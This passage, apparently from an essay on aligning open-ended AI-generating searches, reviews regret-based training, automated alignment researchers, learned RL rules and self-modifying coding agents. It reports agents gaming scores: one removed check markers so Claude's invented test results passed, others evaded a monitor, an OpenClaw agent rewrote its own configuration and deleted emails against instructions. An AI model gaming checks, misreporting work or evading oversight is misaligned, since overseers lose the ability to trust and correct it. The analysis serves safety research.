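A designer could specify the objective directly, instead of relying on selection to produce it, and have the outer loop search only for a good way to learn. MAML and Real's architecture search already work like this. A more ambitious design gives the agent a hand-coded planner that takes whichever action a separate network predicts will bring the most reward. Training scores that network on accuracy, so it corrects false predictions even when they happen to lead to good behaviour. The agent also has less to gain from developing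 its own search, since the planner already provides one.

This would put the objective in a known place, but it would not determine what the objective is in new situations. A network trained only on red doors may predict reward for doors or for redness, and either way its predictions will be equally accurate in training.

The experiments give further reasons for doubt. The agents that ran past the coin had trained on a correct written reward, and population-based training changed what learners did but not their written objective.

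Writing the objective by hand can also reduce performance. For example, Sorg's short-sighted bird ate far more worms when its reward mostly favoured novelty. A designer who rules out such proxies may get a weaker learner. The outer loop may also build similar preferences into the starting weights or the architecture if it can still change them.

### Finding the environments that expose a proxy

Langosco and colleagues could reduce the coin problem by moving the coin because they already knew which feature to vary. The designer of an AI-GA would not know which proxies its agents had learned. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study a way to find environments that reveal such proxies without knowing in advance what they are.

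Their method uses regret, the same measure that guided the choice of tasks for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. For a policy π in an environment θ, it is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average score over a fixed mixture of environments. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any environment is as small as possible. In practice this becomes a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the environments where the agent's regret is highest.

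Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for finding cheese in a maze. In 999 mazes out of 1,000 the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the other it is somewhere else. One policy goes to the top left corner in every maze. Another looks for the cheese and finds it 98% of the time, wherever it is. The best possible score is 1 in both kinds of maze.

| Policy | Score, cheese in corner | Score, cheese elsewhere | Average score in training | Largest regret |
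|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Look for the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training on average score favors the corner policy, which has the wrong goal. Even a perfect cheese-seeker would score only 0.001 higher, a difference that could easily be too small to affect training. Under minimax regret, the adversary responds to the corner policy by presenting only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The policy scores 0 in all of them, so the agent has to learn to look for the cheese.

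Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both results. Let α be the share of revealing environments in training. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can score well enough for training to stop there. How likely this is depends on which policies training tends to find, which the theorem does not cover.

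For minimax regret, they prove that any policy within ε of the optimum loses at most ε on any mixture of the allowed environments. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle do the best thing in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore on average over any mixture.

Regret is zero in a maze where a wall blocks the way to the cheese, because no policy could do better. An adversary that looks for low scores instead is rewarded for choosing such mazes, even though the agent can learn nothing from them. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimized the score, about 80% of the mazes it kept were impossible in most of its runs, compared with about 18% of those the ordinary generator made. The mice it trained did not even learn to find cheese in the corner.

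### How well it worked in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three small worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, which they made more prominent in the agent's input to encourage the wrong goal. The third is the keys-and-chests task, where the revealing levels have more keys than chests. The share of revealing levels ranged from none to all, but most experiments used between one in 100,000 and one in ten.

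They compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods:

- **Prioritized level replay** draws new levels from the ordinary generator and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for training.
- **ACCEL** does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has trained on, so a single revealing level can lead to many more.

Ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels to keep agents from learning the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. Agents that failed on the revealing levels could usually still reach the corner or the dish, so poor navigation alone doesn't explain their failures.

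The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because they also try out levels that they don't train on. The extra time alone does not explain their advantage. In the dish world, when revealing levels were rarest, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The strongest combination was ACCEL with an exact value for the best possible score, which the researchers calculated by solving each level with a separate program. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested. With no revealing levels, it worked only if the edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese, because an adversary can only present situations that its generator can produce.

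### Where regret-based training fails

The exact calculation is possible in a small maze, but in most environments nobody knows the best possible score, so researchers estimate it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one common method, which uses the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that environment. If the agent has never done well there, the estimate is too low and the regret looks small.

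This happened in the key world, where a revealing level has only three chests. An agent rarely gets a high score in such a level by luck, so the adversary underestimated the score that was possible. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training. Copying levels worsened its results, because it multiplied levels that the estimates had wrongly favoured. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in the recent paper *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

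Training can also get stuck when an agent can't see everything. Suppose a goal is at one end of a T-shaped corridor, but the agent can't tell which end. The right choice earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1, so the agent can do no better than 0 on average, and its regret stays at 1. An ordinary maze worth 0.9 points can never produce a regret above 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the corridor, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects the maze. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) confirms that learning can stop too early for this reason, and presents a method that lets it continue.

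The most important limit for an AI-GA is that the method assumes a correct reward. If the reward for an unusual environment is wrong, the adversary will find that environment and efficiently train the agent towards the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be unreliable in such environments. Regret-based training therefore addresses inner alignment but not outer alignment. In a complete AI-GA that also generates its rewards, low regret would mean only that an agent does well on whatever reward the search produced.

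The guarantee also covers only the environments the generator can make. A learner that could tell these from real use might pursue the intended goal only in generated environments, and no amount of searching among them would reveal this. But more capable AI should also make more capable adversaries, which could find or build rare situations that today's methods miss. The researchers therefore expect the approach to improve as agents become more powerful.

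### Selecting on what is inside a learner

If behaviour can't distinguish two objectives, the outer loop could look inside the learner as well. Suppose B is a learner's score for behaviour and D is a detector's estimate of how likely it is that the learner has the wrong objective. The loop could then select for

S = B − λD

where λ sets how much the detector's reading counts.

No experiment described so far does this for goals, and nobody yet has a suitable detector. Even the probes in the Sokoban network found only plans. Detecting goals would be harder in an AI-GA. Ecoffet and colleagues note that many interpretability methods need manual analysis and suit particular architectures, while an open-ended search may invent entirely new architectures. Understanding each one could be like reverse-engineering a brain, so they want research on methods that work automatically on unfamiliar designs.

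Even a good detector could become unreliable once the loop selects on it. A learner can lower D by losing the wrong objective or by holding it in a form that the detector misses, and both changes improve its score equally. Neither requires the learner to intend anything. Suppose that out of 1,000 learners, 500 have the right objective, 490 have a wrong one that the detector catches, and 10 have a wrong one that it misses. Selection removes the 490, leaving only 2% of the survivors with the wrong objective. But if the hidden objective is also a useful proxy, like the thirst penalty, and gives those learners 10% more offspring per generation than the others, they make up about 70% of the population after 50 generations, and the detector still flags none of them.

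A designer could keep one detector out of the selection and use it only to check the final learners. If it finds a problem, the designer learns that the search has failed. But if the designer then reruns the search until this detector also finds no problems, the detector has become part of the selection.

### Human judgement and models of it

People could also select learners directly, as breeders do. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which agents reproduce, adjust the incentives as the search proceeds, or stop an agent that is about to cause harm. This helps most with outer alignment, because a person can reject an outcome that no one thought to rule out in advance. In early experiments that combined human selection with a search for novelty, human input made the search more efficient, but nobody had tested whether it also made the results safer.

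The main obstacle to human selection is the number of decisions. A person who spent one minute judging each of the 20,000 networks in Real's architecture search would need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, and an AI-GA would probably produce far more candidates that each take far longer to judge. A model trained to predict people's preferences could replace most of these human judgments. Researchers had already used such models successfully in ordinary reinforcement learning, and Ecoffet and colleagues propose trying them in open-ended evolution.

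The search would then select for whatever the model rates highly, including anything it rates highly by mistake. Human judges have a similar weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people optimize AI agents to do research, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that human reviewers are unlikely to notice. The argument is about research papers, but it should apply to any search that discards the errors its judges notice.

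Approval may also go out of date. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, point out that a system that keeps producing new things can pass a safety check today and exceed the acceptable risk later. They cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Human judges of an open-ended search would therefore need to keep judging and to update their guidance as the agents and environments changed.

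### Training a controller to choose the incentives

Experimenters can't easily predict which incentives will produce the agents they want, so Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a controller to choose the incentives. The experimenter states the ideal objective exactly and gives it to the controller. The controller chooses explicit incentives, an open-ended search runs with them, and the experimenter scores the resulting agents by the ideal objective. Training then adjusts the controller so that its next choice leads to better agents. In a simulated world, for instance, the controller might learn to direct breeding toward a particular outcome.

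Evolved Policy Gradients is an early step in this direction, and the 2009 search for reward functions was a very simple case of the same idea.

The controller's main limitation is that someone must first specify the ideal objective exactly, which is the hardest part of outer alignment. The proposal is more useful as an experiment to test whether an open-ended search can be steered at all. If a controller failed with a perfectly specified objective, there would be little hope of steering the search towards a vague one.

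The controller also adds a loop with the same weakness as the others. It learns from how agents behave in the searches used to train it, so it might choose incentives that produce the right behaviour there for the wrong reasons. Training it would also take a lot of compute. Running a hundred searches the size of Real's, one after another on the same machines, would take almost two years.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest experiments that need fewer resources. One is to run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random events, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they end up with very different agents, choosing the incentives probably gives the designer only limited control over the outcome. Another experiment would test whether a search can discover many new behaviours without ever running one that crashes a robot into a wall. Selection normally works by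 trying candidates and rejecting the bad ones, which is a poor method if trying a bad one even once could do serious harm.

### Automated researchers aimed at known failures

By 2026, AI systems could search more directly, by selecting training methods that reduce a known alignment failure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported such an experiment. Its outer loop consisted of AI agents that proposed ways to train small language models. The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs), power seeking and reward hacking.

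For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then wrote a short paper describing a training method.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
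4. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks and posted the score, and the agent started again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third averages 60%, but its geometric mean is zero, so a method has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. This criterion works on the same principle as varied training environments. When the researchers used a single benchmark as the criterion, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

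Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that with several benchmarks, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The methods also improved almost all results in Petri, an automated audit that generates new conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

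Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average across six people's ideas was 20%. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

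As with the bees, the search worsened a trait that counted for little in the selection. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests were so small that a drop of about 11 points could pass.

The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents reran the same method, hoping for a lucky score. Others created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or described a forbidden plan in a way that might get past the monitor. None of these attempts became a winning method. But a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared weights among the reasons to expect AI systems to make correlated mistakes. Chen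 and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap. The released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agents used Petri scores to select methods, so a good Petri score is weaker evidence here than in the main study, where nobody selected on it. As a partial safeguard, the researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to detect that it was being tested.

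These results all concern behaviour. Nobody identified an objective inside the trained models, so a method could have taught a model to answer honestly on anything that resembles a deception test while leaving its other tendencies unchanged. The results on unseen benchmarks and new conversations make this less likely but can't rule it out. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which an AI-GA would go on to apply.

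Such a search also depends on a good measure of the failure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact and reports that the metrics often missed the spirit of the task and that agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly. In an earlier study of automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. If a failure is very rare, or appears only in models more capable than today's, the search may have no benchmark to optimize for.

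## Outer loops that write learning rules and agent code, 2020 to 2026

Before 2020, most outer loops produced learners only for small worlds like those used in the search. Since then, researchers have used outer loops to find learning rules that work on unfamiliar tasks. They have also used outer loops with language models to write the code of agents that do practical software work. Newer loops often leave the learning rule unchanged and modify the prompts, tools and code around a company's already trained model. In such a system, much of what the learner pursues may be set before the outer loop starts.

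### Letting the search decide what to predict

Most reinforcement-learning methods have two parts that people designed, a rule for adjusting the policy and a value function. The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, and it helps when the reward for an action arrives much later. Earlier researchers had searched for the rule and kept the value function. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for both at once.

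Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network with parameters η. The agent that uses it has to output its action probabilities π and also y, a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. After every 20 steps, LPG goes through the agent's recent experience from the last step to the first. For each step, its input is the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and y before and after that action. It outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent changes its weights θ in the direction

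Δθ ∝ 𝔼[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α ∇D(y, ŷ)]

The first term raises the probability of the chosen action a in situation s if π̂ is positive and lowers it if π̂ is negative. The second term moves y towards ŷ, where D measures how much the two differ and α sets the term's weight.

Suppose an action at step 5 leads to a reward at step 15. Because LPG works backwards, it has processed the reward by the time it reaches the action. If the reward comes at step 200 instead, the first 20 steps do not include it, and LPG can credit the action only if y at the end of those steps indicates that a reward is likely. Nobody programmed LPG to use y this way, and at the start of the search y had no effect on behaviour.

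The outer loop looks for the rule whose agents do best at the end of their training:

η* = arg max over η of 𝔼[G]

where G is the return that the agent finally achieves, averaged over environments and random starting weights. The search works as follows.

1. It starts many agents with random weights, each in its own environment.
2. Each agent updates its weights several times using the current rule.
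3. The program calculates how a small change in η would have affected each agent's return after those updates, and moves η in the direction that helps most on average.
4. When an agent reaches the end of its lifetime, a new agent in a newly drawn environment takes its place.

Oh and colleagues searched for the rule using 15 simple environments, including grid worlds with good and bad objects and "chains" in which the first action determines a reward at the end. In most of them, LPG outperformed A2C, a standard hand-designed method. They then used the rule to train agents on Atari video games, which were not part of the search. The agents beat human scores on 14 games, although LPG was behind A2C overall. Rules found using more of the simple environments did better on Atari.

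The list y came to work much like a value function. A small network could calculate the true value of a situation from y almost as well as from a conventional estimate, and could also recover values that discount later rewards more heavily. When the researchers supplied an ordinary value function and searched only for the policy part of the rule, the result was much worse.

### DiscoRL and its tests

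*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger search. Its method, DiscoRL, uses a "meta-network" to define the loss for the agent's policy and predictions, and the outer loop can train hundreds of agents in parallel. The first rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games and three-dimensional tasks not used in that search. They then added both collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

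On several of these benchmarks, DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods. It could also train agents much larger than those in the search, and it improved with more varied environments. The search for both rules used the Atari games, so the results on unfamiliar games are better evidence that the rules are general. Some of the discovered predictions were about large rewards in the near future, and others were about how random the agent's choices would soon be.

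DiscoRL weakens Byrnes's objection that an outer loop would be too slow to supply a complex learning algorithm. Byrnes had discussed a short loss function found by the search that Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes. That search kept a population of about 300 algorithms and found good losses after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. DiscoRL's rule, by contrast, is a neural network that nobody wrote, and it competes with the best human designs. But people still designed almost everything around it, including the agents' networks and the method that trains them.

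Running such a search no longer requires a large laboratory. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows DiscoRL's procedure but trains its agents on generated games, combining two of Clune's pillars. The search took about 616 GPU-hours, or roughly three days on eight GPUs. To save money, its agents lived for only 100,000 to 1 million steps, 200 times fewer than DiscoRL's agents, and the paper did not show that they had finished learning by then. Such short lives may favour rules that help agents early, much as a short life made the thirst penalty useful.

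The environments in DiscoRL's search had one learning agent each. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed method, on tasks where several agents learn together. Tuning the learning rate and the pressure to explore raised Disco103's score by only 0.001 on a flocking task and 0.016 on a navigation task, compared with 0.062 and 0.121 for MAPPO, though only the 0.062 was clearly above zero. Either Disco103's default values were already close to the best or these two settings have little influence on it. If they have little influence, an engineer would have fewer ways to correct a discovered rule in an unfamiliar environment.

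### Does the agent still maximize its reward?

The outer loops in both studies score rules by return, and the rules they find take reward as an input. But the agent updates its weights by following the rule, which is not guaranteed to increase its return in a new environment. Oh and colleagues note that the search selected the meaning of y only because it improved performance, so the predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. But in their tests, two different starting lists converged to almost the same values.

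LPG failed on some games. On Yars' Revenge, for example, its agent settled too early on a mediocre policy. This is a failure of competence, not evidence of a different goal.

LPG's inputs also rule out some goals. It receives only rewards, probabilities and predictions, not the agent's observations, so it can't contain a preference for red doors. The predictions depend on the observations, but every new agent starts with random weights, so the meaning of a prediction doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. LPG could still favour certain patterns, such as early rewards over later ones, if these had usually gone with high returns during the search. The agent it trains could also learn on its own to head for red doors.

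Another way to protect the objective is to restrict the search. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) searches within Mirror Learning, a family of algorithms that provably improve the return at each update and converge to an optimal policy. The outer loop searches only for the term that limits how far the policy moves in a single update. People write the objective, and the search affects only how the agent optimizes it. The proof assumes exact updates, which neural network training only approximates, and the search can't find a better rule outside the family.

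### A language model that programs other agents

From about 2023, researchers also used language models to propose the changes in an outer loop. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) did this in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* to search for agents written in code. Each agent is a program that calls a language model, perhaps many times, to answer a question. For example, it might request several answers, have the model criticize each one, and then combine them.

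The Meta Agent Search algorithm uses a "meta agent" running on GPT-4 to write new agents. Each one is a single Python function within a framework of under 100 lines.

1. The archive starts with well-known designs, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
2. The meta agent looks at the archive, describes an idea for an interestingly new agent, and programs it. It then reviews its design twice to check that it is novel.
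3. The program runs the agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the loop repeats 25 or 30 times.

To save money, the agents themselves ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The table below compares the best agent from each search with the best hand-designed one.

| Test | Hand-designed | Meta Agent Search |
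|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages (%) | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Questions on many subjects (%) | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (%) | 31.6 | 34.6 |
| Small ARC grid puzzles (%) | 8.0 | 13.7 |

Only the gains in reading and mathematics are clearly larger than the margins of error. The researchers picked their top ARC agents by their scores on the test questions, so the ARC figure is probably too high. But agents from the mathematics search did well on other tests too. One solved 69.5% of the problems in a separate set, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent.

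An objective could be in any of three places here. Hu and colleagues wrote the instructions to the meta agent, and the prompts inside each discovered agent are ordinary text, so both are easy to inspect. They consider this a safety advantage because people can read and audit the design. The third place is the language model, whose weights the search doesn't change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent stays the same even as the agents it writes improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed this separation in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by having coding agents edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on coding problems instead.

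The first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round of the search produced one new agent.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the records of its own attempts at the coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
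3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In tests on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, 80 rounds raised the best score from 20.0% to 50.0%. One run took about two weeks. The agents gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a child did worse than its parent, so a search that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage. Versions of the method without the archive, or with a fixed agent making the changes, did worse.

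On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Almost a third of the gain on the 50 tasks was therefore probably luck or specific to those tasks. The best SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot, solving 28.9%, but the best Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

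Zhang and colleagues expected progress to build on itself because an agent that codes better should be better at editing its own code. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. The agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and in these experiments they couldn't retrain the language model either.

### A perfect score from a removed marker

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to reduce a fault in the language model, Claude. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes reported that all the tests had passed when it had not run any.

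To detect invented tool results, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in its record whenever it really used a tool. When Claude invented a result, it tended to imitate the record, including the markers, so a checking program looked for them in Claude's own text. An agent earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented results. An agent that avoided them completely could earn another point if Claude used a tool in every call. The final score was the average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

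During 150 rounds, one line of agents got better at detecting results that Claude had invented and removed them from its text. The best agent in this line scored 1.67. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but Claude still invented results. The second modification had removed the markers from the record, despite an instruction not to change them. With no markers to imitate, Claude invented results without them, so the checking program detected none of them.

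Anyone who saw only the scores would have chosen agent 114. Zhang and colleagues found the trick because they could read the change in its code. They had also hidden the checking program from the agents, because agents gamed the score more often when they could see that program.

### Gaming a score and having another goal

Agent 114 did what the outer loop rewarded, so its behaviour was a failure of outer alignment. With a check that agents couldn't disable, its score would have fallen and selection would have favoured other agents. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, ran past the coin even though their reward was correct.

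We can infer little from this case about what agent 114 was trying to do. Comments in the new code describe the edit as a change to a structured format. The edit could have been a reorganization that disabled the check by accident, and the score would have been just as high. But hiding the checking program reduced gaming, which suggests that gaming was not always an accident and that some agents used what they knew about the check. They may have done so because a language model told to raise a score will sometimes look for a shortcut, even without a lasting goal of its own.

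### What a pretrained model brings with it

POET's walkers and LPG's agents started with random weights, so any aims they developed had to come from the loops that trained them. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine started with Claude, which Anthropic had already trained to follow instructions and be helpful, and the outer loop changed only the code around the model.

Zhang and colleagues could therefore swap the model and keep the code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not the model used during evolution, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The evolved code evidently contains methods that several models can use. Dispositions such as a willingness to refuse harmful requests presumably come mostly from the model.

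Turner described the problem that a genome can't point to a concept the brain has not yet formed. A pretrained model also reduces this problem, because it already has concepts such as honesty that a prompt can name. Naming a concept doesn't ensure that the model will act on it, but the outer loop no longer has to rely on crude signals such as hunger.

All the agents in a run share the same frozen model, which also limits what selection can correct. If the model has an unwanted aim, every agent has it. Selection can favour code that keeps the aim from affecting behaviour, but it can't replace the model with a better one. The same model also proposes the changes. Random mutations have no tendency towards any goal, but a model with an aim of its own could, in principle, write changes that serve it. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated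 environments with strict time limits.

| System | What the outer loop changes | What it scores | Where an objective could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG and DiscoRL | The learning rule | Return of the trained agents | The rule and the agents' weights |
| Meta Agent Search | Code written by a fixed meta agent | Correct answers | Prompts and the model's weights |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Coding tasks solved | Prompts, code and the model's weights |

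### Measured drift

Useful dispositions from earlier training can also weaken as an agent keeps changing. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured this in agents that improve through their own experience. They describe an agent by its model, memory, tools and workflow, which an "evolution function" updates after each task to improve performance. The performance measure usually doesn't include safety.

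In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its weights never changed. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its input.

| Response to harmful requests | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the attack | 0.6% | 20.6% |

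No one had trained or told the agent to be less careful. Refusing harmful requests didn't help it solve SWE-bench problems, so the loop didn't select for that behaviour. This resembles the drift in Ackley and Littman's agents, whose inherited goals could decay once success no longer depended on them. The experimental comparison doesn't show whether the content of the strategies caused the change or whether a long text about coding would have had the same effect.

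An agent can also learn a poor proxy from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one, reassurance and advice to breathe deeply had worked well with earlier patients, and the agent gave the same response to someone who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, this figure measures how easily a misleading record can influence a model, not how often such records arise in practice.

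Training on self-generated tasks changes the weights too. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training with Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten, safety declined gradually. Some of these models had never been separately trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safety to lose than a finished assistant. A computer-use agent initially avoided phishing sites but lost this caution altogether after practising on its own failures.

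Agents that make or collect tools pose a different risk. Shao and colleagues report that such agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet almost 93% of the time. These are mostly failures of judgement and don't indicate a new goal.

The same is true of an incident that Sheth and colleagues describe, in which an agent running on OpenClaw deleted emails from a user's inbox, although the user had told it to ask for confirmation first. When the agent's working memory filled up, the program condensed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent then continued to pursue the same goal without that limit on how it could do so.

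### Later self-modifying systems

Later systems give agents more control over the search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets agents edit the procedure for modifying agents. If agents could edit the scoring as well, they could remove a check like the one in the marker experiment as part of the normal search, and there would be no fixed outer criterion to compare their goals with.

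The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers other variants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, rather than between generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of a clade, which is an agent together with its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks but its descendants average 40%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 55%. Selection by clade would prefer the second agent. Clade performance is closer to biological fitness, which depends on descendants, than an agent's own score is. The search also relies less on the assumption that good coders are good at improving themselves, because it can measure the improvement in their descendants.

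*DiscoGen* (2026) includes an experiment with an additional outer loop. A program improves the instructions for an AI agent, the agent develops reinforcement-learning algorithms, and those algorithms train other agents to play Atari games. In one resulting prompt, the goal is good performance on two visible games and on hidden ones. The prompt includes advice to use 128 to 192 units in a layer and a warning that 256 can be harmful. It also names one of the hidden games, Asterix, and lists the visible-game scores that accompanied the best Asterix result. Asterix was therefore excluded from the agent's training tasks but not hidden from the loop that wrote the instructions. The advice about network size is a proxy for performance, and it is useful only if future games resemble these.

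### Going ahead or waiting

Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers but thinks the benefits are likely to outweigh them. He hopes that superintelligence could cure all diseases and create abundance without further damage to the environment. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, and concludes that people who care about safety should help build it.

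Clune also argues that open-ended search can make AI safer. His examples are Rainbow Teaming, which generates varied prompts to attack a model, and Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model looks for surprising abilities and failures. Such tools can find faults that people would miss, but only if the faults show in behaviour. The statement's argument from inevitability is also incomplete, because Clune doesn't discuss the possibility that another well-funded company could bring self-improving AI sooner and leave less time for safety research.

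Sheth and colleagues want safety research to come before deployment and further development. They define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if someone who stopped learning about the system today would eventually find them harder to predict, and learnable if someone who kept watching would get better at predicting them. Safety approvals of such a system can therefore go out of date.

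Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment. A system could meet both conditions and remain harmless, for instance by inventing increasingly unusual board games. The Darwin Gödel Machine also fits their description imperfectly, because it has a fixed score. Sheth and colleagues place today's self-modifying agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems, and expect these agents to pose weaker forms of the same risks.

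Clune agrees with Sheth's group that the risks are serious, but they disagree about when the safety work has to happen. Clune says his company will prioritize safety and "scale those efforts as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. This approach depends on the company noticing in time that more safety work is needed. With agent 114, the researchers noticed the trick because it was visible in a short piece of readable code. In the inbox incident, the user noticed only after the agent had begun deleting messages, and couldn't stop it remotely.
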